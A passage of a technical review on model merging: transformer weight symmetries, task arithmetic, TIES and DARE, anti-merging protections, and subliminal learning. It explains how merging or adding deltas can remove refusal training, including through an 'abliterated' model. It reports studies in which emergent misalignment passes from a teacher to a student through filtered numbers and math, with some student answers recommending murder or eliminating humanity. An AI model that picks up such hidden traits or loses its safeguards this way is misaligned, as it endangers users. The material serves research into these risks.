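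Some networks of this kind connect without alignment, which supports the idea that symmetry is a real obstacle. Others don't, and Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*. Real data occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs, so a unit cut off from one pixel can often reconstruct it from neighbouring pixels and play the same role as a unit that receives it directly. The symmetry is formally broken but still holds approximately on the data. According to Bürgin and colleagues, the effect of breaking it depends on whether swapping two units' roles would require much larger weights, since training tends to favour small ones.

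### The extra symmetries of transformers

Language models are nearly all transformers, and reordering units is only a small part of their freedom. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. Attention heads move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately. There are four main ways to rewrite the weights without changing the output:

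- **Feed-forward units** can change places, as in the two-unit example.
- **Attention heads** within a layer can change places, because the layer adds up their outputs.
- **Inside a head**, two pairs of matrices matter only through their products. The query and key matrices together determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. Any invertible matrix applied to one member of a pair can be cancelled in the other.
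- **The residual stream** can be rotated as a whole, if every matrix that writes to it applies the rotation and every matrix that reads from it reverses the rotation.

The third item can be shown with single numbers. If one head has a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3, and another has −2 and −3, both products are 6 and the heads behave identically. But their average has weights of 0 and 0, so it ignores its input, like the averaged two-unit network.

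Rotation works because RMSNorm, the normalization in many transformers, divides a vector by a measure of its length, which rotation doesn't change. Older layer normalization can be converted to RMSNorm by moving some of its arithmetic into neighbouring weights. This freedom to rotate is consistent with McCann's finding that the internal coordinates of separately trained small transformers appear to differ by a random rotation.

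These freedoms depend on the architecture. Many current language models use rotary position encoding, which inserts a rotation between the query and key matrices. The rotation depends on the distance between two tokens, and an invertible matrix cancels only if it commutes with the rotations for all distances. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, proved that this leaves only a separate rotation and rescaling for each pair of coordinates. A head with 128 dimensions therefore has 128 adjustable numbers for the query and key matrices instead of 16,384. Rotary encoding does not reduce the freedom in the value and output matrices. An alignment method designed for models without rotary encoding could therefore change the function of a model that has it.

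*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) used these wider symmetries to align small transformers trained from different random weights. Its learned matching starts from the result of weight matching, then repeatedly blends the two models in roughly equal parts, measures the blend's loss on training data, and adjusts the permutations and the rotation to lower that loss. The table gives the loss barriers. The method in the fourth row can only reorder the residual stream, not apply a general rotation to it.

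| Method | Image transformer, CIFAR-10 | Image transformer, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The improvement between the last two rows came mostly from small corrections to the rotation. Learned matching hardly changed the order of heads and units that weight matching had found, but it needed weight matching as a starting point. For image transformers, the barrier vanished within one or two epochs when learning started from weight matching, but was still there after 15 epochs when it started from scratch.

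Theus and colleagues also aligned image transformers of different widths, because a rotation can embed a narrow residual stream in a wider one. For these pairs, the loss stayed low only in blends weighted towards the larger model.

### Alignment at a billion weights

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied the approach to released language models. Most of their pairs come from Pythia, a family of open models. The models in each pair have the same architecture, but one was trained on the full dataset and the other on a deduplicated version. Li and Shen don't report whether the models also started from different random weights, but the large barriers before alignment show that they did not share a basin.

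Dual learned matching trains a transformation for each of the two models instead of fitting one to the other. A single transformation of one model can provably achieve the same result, but training two seems to make the search easier. For Pythia-1B, the two-sided version reached a barrier of 0.23, compared with 0.28 for the one-sided version.

| Pair | No alignment | Weight matching | Dual learned matching |
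|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | – | 0.18 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | – | 1.53 |

Weight matching, which produced much of the improvement in the small transformers, barely helps here and makes two of the pairs slightly worse. Nearly all of the improvement comes from training the transformations on data. For the Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights, this training took 50,000 steps, or about 400 million tokens, on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

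This training also makes the barriers harder to interpret, because the blends learn something from WikiText that the original models did not. The two Pythia-1B models have a perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better) of about 17.7 on WikiText. After alignment, a blend with 90% of one and 10% of the other has a perplexity of about 13, better than either original, and the midpoint has 22.3. Kiss and colleagues found that aligned image classifiers also improve slightly near the ends of the line, but by at most about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on average.

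The transformations preserve the function of the two original models by design, but they can tune the blends in between to the text used for training. The midpoint's barrier of 0.23 is measured against the untuned originals. Its loss is about 0.53 higher than that of the blends near the ends.

Results on other tasks are even weaker. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original Pythia-1B model answered 83.9% correctly, the unaligned average 35.5% and the aligned average 64.4%. On PIQA, which has two-choice questions about everyday physical situations, the scores were 71.0%, 54.4% and 56.4%. The aligned average still works as a language model, but it has lost much of the ability of the models it was made from. Li and Shen suggest that training the alignment further might help.

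OLMo-7B is the clearest exception to the low barriers. Alignment removed about four fifths of its barrier, but the midpoint still has a perplexity of 51.8, compared with 10.8 and 11.6 for the originals. Size can't be the reason, since Pythia-6.9B is about as large. Li and Shen mention training data, initialization and the course of training as possible causes, without deciding between them. Another pair, with 1.8 billion weights and entirely different training sets, ended with a barrier of 0.55, which is consistent with the data playing a role.

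Alignment can bring separately trained language models much closer together, but averaging them still works far less well than averaging models that share an initialization. The experiments also used base models without refusal training, so they don't show whether models trained to refuse harmful requests would still do so after being aligned and averaged. A more modest use of the same methods is to transfer a delta from one version of a base model to the next.

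### Making a model impossible to merge

The same symmetries can be used to prevent merging. Someone who publishes a fine-tuned model may not want others to merge it, for example because merging could remove its safety training or hide where its abilities came from. *Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MergeLock, which prevents merging by changing the coordinates in which the model's weights are written. In every attention head, it pairs the query weights with the key weights and the value weights with the output weights. It multiplies one matrix in each pair by a random invertible matrix and the other by the inverse, so the model's outputs stay the same. The owner can keep the random matrices and give them to anyone with permission to merge, who can then undo the change.

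They tested it on image classifiers fine-tuned from one CLIP checkpoint for eight different tasks. Merging the scene classifier with each of the other seven, by adding up their deltas, gave an average accuracy of 78.1% before the rewrite and 3.8% after it. The other seven classifiers had similar results after the rewrite, with averages between 3.4% and 10.0%. Fine-tuning had moved the scene classifier's query and key weights a distance of only 0.3 from the checkpoint, while the rewrite moved them 270.

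This is strong evidence that compatibility between related models depends on the coordinates their weights are written in, and not only on the function they compute. The rewritten classifier has the same ancestor and gives the same answer to every input, yet its weights are no longer compatible with those of related models. The random matrices cancel inside each head, so the residual stream is unchanged. A steering direction taken from a related model should therefore still work in the rewritten model, although a related model's delta for the attention weights would not.

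The strength of the protection depends on how the weights are rewritten. An earlier method, PaRaMS, reorders the feed-forward units and rescales the attention weights. It lowered the scene classifier's average to 5.9%, but aligning the models before merging brought it back to 77.8%. The same kind of attack on MergeLock raised the average only from 3.8% to 5.4%. But that attack searched only for rotations, and MergeLock uses more general matrices that no rotation can undo. Someone with the public checkpoint could probably do much better, because fine-tuning hardly changes these weights, so comparing the protected matrices with those in the checkpoint gives a good estimate of each random matrix.

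Tran and colleagues' result also limits the method. In a model with rotary position encoding, most of these changes to the query and key weights would alter the output, so the protection would have to rely mainly on the value and output weights.

*Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that MergeLock is also unsuitable for LoRA adapters. Its random matrices cancel only when they act on the complete weights, but an adapter's publisher controls only the correction added to those weights. Applying MergeLock to adapters for one CLIP model reduced average accuracy from 88.1% to about 6% or less, even without any merging.

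TRAP² instead leaves the coordinates unchanged. During fine-tuning, it lowers the adapter's loss at full strength and raises it at other strengths. Averaging two adapters halves the strength of each, and a protected adapter fails at half strength. Used alone, the protected adapters were as accurate as ordinary ones. Merging one with an ordinary adapter damaged performance on both tasks, even though the two had the same base model and coordinates.

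## Why does adding a weight difference transfer a behaviour?

Averaging two models trained from the same checkpoint halves the change each one made, while adding both deltas to the checkpoint keeps both changes at full size. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) called adding and subtracting deltas "task arithmetic" and tested it on image and language models.

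### Adding, subtracting and combining deltas

Let θ₀ be the weights of the common checkpoint, and let τ be a delta, meaning a fine-tuned model's weights minus θ₀. Adding two deltas to the checkpoint gives θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂), which should be able to do both tasks. Subtracting a delta gives θ₀ − λτ, which should lose whatever the fine-tuning taught. Ilharco and colleagues chose the strength λ by trying several values on held-out data.

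The best-known result in "Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" comes from negating a weight difference. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments with high toxicity scores, subtracted the resulting weight difference from the original model, and had a classifier judge 1,000 of the new model's outputs.

| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
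| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Original minus the toxic delta | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to raise its loss on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |
| Original plus a random delta of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Subtracting the weight difference cut toxic outputs from 48 in 1,000 to 8, with a small increase in perplexity, and did better than training on clean comments. Training the model to raise its loss on toxic comments also removed toxic outputs, but it destroyed the model's ability to write. The random weight difference had no effect, so the direction of the change matters and not just its size.

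Adding weight differences worked well for image classifiers. Models that combined the differences from two of eight tasks kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two separate fine-tuned models. The best model that combined all eight kept 91.2%.

Ilharco and colleagues also combined deltas by analogy, to stand in for training data they didn't have. To judge whether Yelp reviews are positive without any labelled Yelp reviews, they used

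Yelp sentiment ≈ Amazon sentiment + (Yelp text − Amazon text).

Each term on the right is a delta, and the two "text" deltas come from training on unlabelled reviews. Including them raised the smallest model's accuracy from 88.6% with the Amazon delta alone to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% for training on labelled Yelp reviews. The largest model gained only 0.1 points.

### The first-order argument

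Write *f*(*x*; θ) for the output of a model with weights θ on an input *x*. For a small change τ in the weights, calculus gives

*f*(*x*; θ₀ + τ) ≈ *f*(*x*; θ₀) + *J*(*x*)τ.

*J*(*x*), the Jacobian, is a table of derivatives: how much each output moves per unit of change in each weight, starting from θ₀. With two deltas, the formula becomes

*f*(*x*; θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) ≈ *f*(*x*; θ₀) + *J*(*x*)τ₁ + *J*(*x*)τ₂.

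As long as the approximation holds, adding weight changes together also adds their effects on the output. Subtracting a weight difference reverses its effect, and halving it halves the effect.

The formula also explains why the models need a common ancestor. Fine-tuning finds a τ for which *J*(*x*)τ is a useful change in one model's output. If someone adds τ to another model, the effect depends on that model's Jacobian. A light fine-tune of the same checkpoint has nearly the same Jacobian, so the effect carries over. In a model that computes the same function but has its neurons in a different order, the columns of the Jacobian are also in a different order, so most of the numbers in τ change the wrong weights.

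Besides having additive effects, the second delta must barely change the outputs on the first task's inputs, which means that *J*(*x*)τ₂ must be close to zero for those inputs. For example, a toy model with two weights could output a refusal score, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and refuse when the score is above 2. A harmful request is the input (1, 0), a programming question is (0, 1), and the base weights are (1, 1).

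| Deltas added to the base | Score, harmful request | Score, programming question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Safety (2, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| Narrow code (0, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| Safety + narrow code | 3 | 0 |
| Broad code (−1.5, −1) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Safety + broad code | 1.5 | 0 |

The narrow code delta affects only programming questions, so the model that combines it with the safety delta still refuses harmful requests. The broad code delta, which might come from data where the assistant obeys every instruction, also lowers the score on harmful requests, so the combined model answers them. The effects still add exactly (1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5), so even a perfectly linear model can lose a behaviour when someone adds an unrelated delta.

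Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call the favourable case weight disentanglement. A model has this property for a set of deltas if, with all of them added, it behaves on each task's inputs exactly as it would with that task's delta alone, and behaves like the original model on all other inputs. They showed that this property is equivalent to task arithmetic working as intended. Each delta's effect can be arbitrarily nonlinear, provided it is confined to its own task's inputs.

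The definition assumes that no input belongs to two tasks. That is reasonable for traffic signs and satellite photographs, but it fits refusal training badly, because a harmful request can also be a programming question or a medical one.

The angle between two deltas is not a reliable guide to whether they interfere. If harmful requests in the toy model were (1, 0.5), the narrow code delta would lower their score by 0.5, although it is at right angles to the safety delta. Ilharco and colleagues noticed that deltas for different image tasks are nearly at right angles, and speculated that this is why they interfere so little.

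### Where disentanglement comes from

A short calculation suggests what determines interference. According to *Model Merging* (2026), a delta from short fine-tuning is approximately a step against the gradient of the loss. Suppose τ₂ is a single such step of size η. Its effect on an input *x* from the first task is then

*J*(*x*)τ₂ ≈ −η Σ *J*(*x*)*J*(*x*′)ᵀ*g*(*x*′),

where the sum runs over the second task's training examples *x*′, and *g*(*x*′) is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The product *J*(*x*)*J*(*x*′)ᵀ, known as the neural tangent kernel, measures how far the outputs on two inputs depend on the same weights. If the kernel between the two tasks' inputs is near zero, training on one leaves the other alone.

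Pretraining seems to produce this separation. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the eight-task addition with image models that started from random weights instead of a pretrained checkpoint. The individual models averaged 48.5% on their own tasks. The model with all eight weight differences added scored 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%.

The collapse also occurs in a linearized version that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained, which replaces the network with its first-order approximation so that the effects of deltas add exactly. It fell from 27.8% on single tasks to 3.8% after addition. Because the effects add exactly, this drop must come from interference between the tasks, not from long training runs leaving the region where the first-order formula holds. Sharing random starting weights is thus as inadequate for adding deltas as it usually is for averaging.

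### Real fine-tuning is only partly linear

If fine-tuning were linear, adding a delta from ordinary fine-tuning to the linearized model would produce the same behaviour. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tried this with two sizes of CLIP, adding the deltas for eight tasks and tuning their strength separately for each method.

| Model | Smaller CLIP | Larger CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no deltas | 48.4% | 64.4% |
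| Ordinary deltas in the ordinary network | 71.4% | 85.1% |
| Ordinary deltas in the linearized network | 57.1% | 75.2% |
| Deltas trained in the linearized network | 76.5% | 88.5% |

The drop between the second and third rows shows that ordinary deltas rely on nonlinear effects, even when several are added together. The last row shows that linearity is still useful if the network is linearized from the start of training. Deltas trained this way interfere less with each other, which more than makes up for their somewhat weaker performance on single tasks.

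Nonlinearity also allows two deltas to interact. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, *u* and *v*, both equal to 1. Raising either weight by 0.5 raises the output to 1.5, so the first-order prediction for raising both is 2, but the actual output is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The extra 0.25 appears only when the deltas are combined. If both deltas are halved, the extra falls to 0.0625, because this kind of interaction shrinks with the square of the deltas' strength, while the wanted effects shrink in proportion to it. This is one reason the best λ is usually below 1.

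*When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026) measures this interaction in a language model with 1.5 billion weights. It compares the merged model's outputs with a prediction built from each delta's separate effect, including the curvature of that effect. With the deltas scaled to the same size, code and safety interacted more strongly than code and mathematics, by about six points on programming prompts and by more on general instructions. There was no difference on mathematics prompts, so an evaluation that used only those would have missed the problem. A test with a fixed answer format can miss it too. The measure also doesn't capture the kind of cancellation that the broad code delta causes in the toy model, because the effects there add exactly.

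It is unclear whether language models fine-tune more linearly than CLIP. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites experiments that support the first-order approximation for pretrained language models. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) bases a theory of fine-tuning on this approximation, but notes that earlier studies had not measured how closely fine-tuning follows it. The length and intensity of training probably matter more than the type of model. Ilharco and colleagues found that high learning rates harm the sum of two deltas more than the individual models, and that a delta reaches its final direction early. After a few hundred steps, further training hardly improved the sum.

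### Training deltas to be added

According to *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026), disentanglement can come from the pretrained model or from the way the deltas are made. A developer who has to use a given base model can change only how the deltas are made.

In a linearized model, there is an exact expression for the damage that a delta does elsewhere. The average squared change in the output over a set of inputs is

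τᵀ*G*τ, where *G* is the average of *J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*) over those inputs.

A developer can compute *G* once and then penalize this quantity while training any delta. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) uses a compressed approximation of this kind of matrix, so developers don't have to share their training data. But linearized models take about twice as much compute to run.

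In *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026) avoid the extra compute of running a linearized model by training a linearized teacher and an ordinary student together, then keeping only the student. The student learns the task and also copies the activations in the teacher's last hidden layer. Training penalizes both models for changes that would affect how they process a broad reference collection of images or text.

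They then added eight deltas for the smaller CLIP at full strength, without tuning λ. Ordinary deltas gave 32.0% accuracy, well below the 48.4% of the untouched pretrained model. Tuning λ raised this to 73.5%. At full strength, linearized fine-tuning gave 77.4% and the new method gave 88.3%, not far below the 92.8% average of eight separate models.

When Sommariva and colleagues removed one component at a time, the version with the penalty but no teacher came closest to the full method. As the definition of weight disentanglement would suggest, confining each delta's effect to its own inputs therefore seems to matter more than making that effect linear. The method takes roughly three times as long to train, and it can't help with the many public models that others have already fine-tuned.

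### Repairing deltas after training

For existing models, the usual approach is to edit the deltas before adding them. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) addresses two ways a useful change can get lost. Other models' small, unimportant changes can dilute it, and changes in the opposite direction can cancel it.

1. Trim: in each delta, keep the largest changes (typically the top 20%) and set the rest to zero.
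2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Merge: average only the changes with that sign, ignoring zeros, then scale the result and add it to the base.

Suppose four models changed one weight by +0.8, +0.6, −0.5 and +0.05. A plain average gives about +0.24. If trimming removes the last change, the rest sum to +0.9, so TIES elects the positive sign and averages +0.8 and +0.6 to get +0.7. It discards the −0.5, even if that change came from the safety-trained model.

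With tuned settings, TIES averaged 73.6% over eight image tasks, compared with 70.1% for task arithmetic, and 76.9% over seven language tasks with T5-large, compared with 73.3%. With fixed settings, it did worse than task arithmetic on the smaller T5-base, 69.7% against 73.2%. In a separate experiment on eleven tasks, Yadav and colleagues replaced the signs TIES had elected with those from a model trained on all the tasks together. This improved the merged model from 66.4% to 72.0%, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1%. Choosing the wrong signs thus accounts for most of the remaining loss, but getting the right ones requires the joint training that merging is meant to avoid.

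DARE removes changes at random instead. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, describe two steps:

1. Set each entry of the delta to zero with probability *p*.
2. Divide the surviving entries by 1 − *p*.

With *p* = 0.9, about one entry in ten is kept and multiplied by ten. The expected value of every entry stays the same, and so does the expected input to each neuron. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) attributes the small effect on the loss to the law of large numbers, since random errors in a sum of many terms largely cancel.

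How well the errors cancel depends on *p* and the number of terms. If a neuron receives *n* equal contributions from the delta, the typical error is √(*p*/((1 − *p*)*n*)) times their sum. For *n* = 4,096, this is about 5% at *p* = 0.9 and 16% at *p* = 0.99. Contributions of mixed sign give larger relative errors. The typical error shrinks as *n* grows, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that bigger models tolerate more deletion. A mathematics model with 70 billion weights still worked with 99% of its delta deleted, while versions with 7 and 13 billion did not.

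DARE deletes this much to make the deltas of different models overlap less. When Yu and colleagues used task arithmetic to combine models for instruction following, mathematics and programming, DARE raised the score on one programming test from 18.3% to 23.2% but lowered the score on school mathematics problems from 58.5% to 56.5%.

DARE also depends on computing the delta from a model's immediate parent. One programming model in the study descends from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens of code. When Yu and colleagues computed the model's delta from Llama 2, deleting 10% of the entries cut its score on the same programming test from 63.4% to zero. That delta also included the changes from the extra training on code, and its entries were often above 0.01, compared with under 0.0002 for the delta from Code Llama.

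### A test on public fine-tunes

Most of these results come from deltas trained for clearly separate tasks. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested merging on published models instead. They took four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and collected twelve public fine-tunes of each. They merged random subsets of these fine-tunes with six methods and tested the merged models on sixteen standard benchmarks. For each base model, they tested fifteen subsets of each size from two to ten.

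TIES was among the six methods, but DARE was not. Model Stock moves the base model towards the average of the fine-tuned models, and moves it less when they disagree more. TSV-Merge and Iso-C reshape the main directions of the deltas. Subspace Boosting is used on top of other methods to strengthen the weaker directions, and the table gives its results with task arithmetic. The table reports changes in average accuracy, in percentage points relative to the base model.

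| Method | Merges of 2 that beat the base | Merges of 10 that beat the base | Mean change, merges of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 49% | 100% | +0.93 |
| Model Stock | 53% | 80% | +0.11 |
| TIES | 78% | 80% | +0.17 |
| TSV-Merge | 22% | 7% | −2.14 |
| Iso-C | 33% | 0% | −3.73 |
| Task arithmetic + Subspace Boosting | 23% | 98% | +0.89 |

Plain task arithmetic, the oldest of the six methods, was the only one with reliable gains. Subspace Boosting did not improve it on average at this size and did considerable harm in small merges. With all twelve fine-tunes, task arithmetic gained 1.02 points. It also beat the best single fine-tune for three of the four base models.

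The gain is small, but only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes beat their own base model, and on average the fine-tunes were 1.11 points worse. The damage probably differed from one fine-tune to the next and partly cancelled out, as independent errors do in an average.

Two details of the set-up affect the comparison. Hitit and colleagues' formula for task arithmetic adds the deltas at full strength, but they describe the method as effectively averaging them. Averaging would explain why combining twelve deltas did not ruin their model, when adding eight at full strength ruined CLIP. Their TIES settings kept only the top 10% of each delta and applied the result at a tenth of its strength, so TIES could hardly improve or harm the model. The test is better evidence that elaborate methods need clean, separate tasks than that they are useless. When Hitit and colleagues merged only mathematics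 and medical models, the result lost almost no performance.

### What else a delta contains

A weight difference includes everything the model learned from the training data, not only the behaviour researchers name it after. For example, fine-tuning on toxic comments also teaches a model to write short, informal posts about the news. The difference between a base model and its instruct version includes the effects of refusal training, as well as the chat format, the tone of the answers and everything else the model learned in post-training.

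The Yelp analogy works because a weight delta contains more than the target behaviour. The Amazon sentiment delta includes both the ability to judge reviews and familiarity with Amazon's products and phrasing. Subtracting the delta for Amazon text removes some of that familiarity, and adding the delta for Yelp text supplies the Yelp equivalent. Contrastive weight steering applies the same idea to safety. It takes the deltas from two opposite training sets and subtracts one from the other to cancel what they share.

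*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that the original toxicity result did not carry over well to a larger model, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. Subtracting the whole toxic delta could not lower toxicity without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The toxic delta shared a component with deltas from seven unrelated fine-tunes, on material such as physics books and Roman novels, so subtracting it also removed something that all these models had learned. Subtracting only the part that was not shared lowered toxicity without losing the other abilities.

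Subtracting a weight difference does not always reverse the side effects of adding it. Fine-tuning the smaller CLIP on the eight image tasks of Ilharco and colleagues lowered its accuracy on ImageNet, which was not one of them, from 63.4% to 48.2% on average. Subtracting the same deltas also lowered ImageNet accuracy, to 60.9%, whereas a linear effect would have raised it. The pretrained model was presumably near a good point for ImageNet, so moving away in either direction made it worse.

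The public fine-tunes also differed in ways that the benchmarks did not measure. The twelve fine-tunes of the smallest Llama model included one trained for safety and one edited to stop refusing requests, which the community calls "abliterated". None of the sixteen benchmarks tests refusal, so a merge could gain a point of average accuracy and also inherit the abliterated model's failure to refuse, without the scores showing it.

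## Why do traits pass between relatives through unrelated data?

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated data. This requires only the teacher's outputs, whereas adding a delta requires access to a model's weights. When teacher and student start from the same weights, the first-order argument for adding deltas also explains much of this effect. It doesn't explain newer experiments in which traits passed between separately trained models.

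### A preference for owls from lists of numbers

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 nano, one of OpenAI's smaller models, as both teacher and student.

1. Give the teacher a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation) telling it that it loves owls.
2. Ask it 30,000 times to continue a list of numbers.
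3. Discard every answer that breaks a strict number format, and draw 10,000 at random from the rest.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these lists for ten epochs, without the system prompt.
5. Ask this student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 200 times each.

GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards. Four other animals and five trees gave similar results. Numbers from a teacher without a system prompt had no comparable effect, and numbers from teachers that favoured other animals often made the model name the target animal less. The shift therefore depends on the teacher's trait, not just on training on numbers.

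The evidence suggests that the lists contained no hidden reference to owls. The filtered answers used only 16 different characters: digits, spaces and basic punctuation. A language model asked to identify the trait from the data did no better than chance. Cloud and colleagues also put the lists into the prompt of an untrained copy of the student, and its preferences did not change, even when the prompt contained the whole dataset. The preference also passed through short Python programs, after two filters had removed those that contained the animal's name and those that a language model judged to hint at it.

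The effect is less reliable in other models. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, a few animals such as the cat and the penguin transferred strongly, but most hardly transferred at all. The trait that gains most may also not be the teacher's own. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how much more likely each student became to name each colour, animal or city in a set of 30. In 75% of 900 cases, the probability of some other answer, often a closely related one, grew by a larger factor than that of the teacher's trait. For example, a teacher told to prefer emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". A test for the teacher's exact trait can therefore miss much of what the student has learned.

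Students can also acquire abilities this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students picked up their teachers' skill at counting letters and at predicting the outputs of a small random network. None of the system prompts tested, including those with worked examples, made the original model as good as the students at either task.

### Misalignment from numbers and arithmetic

In a test more relevant to safety, Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned the larger GPT-4.1 on code with security holes, which causes emergent misalignment, and then had this teacher produce lists of numbers. Besides applying the format filter, they removed every list containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 187 (the section of California's penal code on murder). They also trained two control teachers, one on secure code and the other on the same insecure code paired with requests for insecure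 code for educational purposes. Training on this second dataset doesn't make a model misaligned.

A judge model then rated the students' answers to eight neutral questions, such as what they would do if they ruled the world. The student of the misaligned teacher gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time. The control students stayed below 1%, and the original GPT-4.1 was at 0%.

Developers are more likely to train on written reasoning than on random numbers, so Cloud and colleagues also had the same teachers solve school mathematics problems step by step. They kept only correct solutions that a judge model rated as well aligned. These filters removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's solutions, compared with 12% and 23% for the two controls. The misaligned teacher's student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, some of which recommended murder or the elimination of humanity.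 The control students again stayed below 1%.

These percentages are not estimates of how often the students would misbehave in ordinary conversation. To make each question resemble the training data, Cloud and colleagues added a line, such as a request for nine more words, one per line. This increased the effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) also found that small changes in context sometimes greatly changed the size of the effect, and that the effect disappeared when fine-tuning left out the chat template, the fixed markers around each turn of a conversation.

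### Which pairs of models transmit

Cloud and colleagues tried every pairing of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o, using only animals that both models in a pair could transmit to a student built from the same model. Students reliably acquired the preference when the teacher was the same model, but the only mismatched pair with reliable transfer was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which transmitted to each other. An OpenAI developer had said in an interview that these two share an initialization, while the mini and nano versions do not. Transfer between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B was also unreliable. These results suggest that the numbers don't carry a meaning that any model could read, since they would then affect any student.

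*Subliminal Learning* (2025), which first announced the effect, stated that it occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. The 2026 version also allows "behaviourally matched" base models, because of an image-classifier experiment described below.

### Why the first step cannot point away from the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the teacher's original weights. The proof is short for squared error. As before, *J*(*x*) is the table of derivatives of the output *f*(*x*; θ) at the common starting weights θ₀, and τ is the teacher's delta, so the trained teacher has weights θ₀ + τ. The student starts at θ₀ and learns to match the teacher's outputs on inputs *x* from any dataset, with the loss

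*L*(θ) = average of ½‖*f*(*x*; θ) − *f*(*x*; θ₀ + τ)‖².

At the student's starting point, the gradient of this loss is the average of

*J*(*x*)ᵀ(*f*(*x*; θ₀) − *f*(*x*; θ₀ + τ)).

If τ is small, the teacher's output is approximately *f*(*x*; θ₀) + *J*(*x*)τ. The two copies of *f*(*x*; θ₀) cancel, which leaves −*J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)τ. Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so the student's first step, with step size η, is

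Δ ≈ η*G*τ, where *G* is the average of *J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*).

To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, take its inner product with the teacher's delta:

τᵀΔ ≈ ητᵀ*G*τ = η × average of ‖*J*(*x*)τ‖².

An average of squares can't be negative, so for a small enough delta the student moves either towards the teacher or at right angles to the teacher's delta. This holds for any training inputs, because the argument doesn't depend on what they mean. If τ was a small gradient step on some loss, such as one that rewards naming owls, then the student's step also lowers that loss, unless the inner product is zero. For the cross-entropy loss normally used in language models, the proof is the same except for an extra matrix between *J*(*x*)ᵀ and *J*(*x*), which can't make the result negative either.

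The student learns from the side effect measured by τᵀ*G*τ, which developers can also penalize when they train deltas to be added. To first order, if a delta changed nothing on the student's training inputs, the student would have nothing to copy.

A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at 1, illustrates why the student's trait always shifts in the same direction as the teacher's. The model's owl score is *a* + 2*b*, which starts at 3, and its answer to a number prompt is 3*a* + *b*, which starts at 4. Training the teacher to raise its owl score moves the weights to *a* = 1.1 and *b* = 1.2, which also raises its number answer to 4.5. A student that starts with both weights at 1 and takes one step of size 0.1 towards the answer 4.5 ends at *a* = 1.15 and *b* = 1.05. Its owl score rises to 3.25, although it trained only on the number.

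If the number answer in both models is instead *a* − 2*b* + 5, it also starts at 4, but the same teacher's answer falls to 3.7. Imitating it moves the student to (0.97, 1.06), and the owl score still rises, to 3.09. Reversing the link between numbers and owls reverses both the change in the teacher's answer and the effect of copying it, so the reversals cancel.

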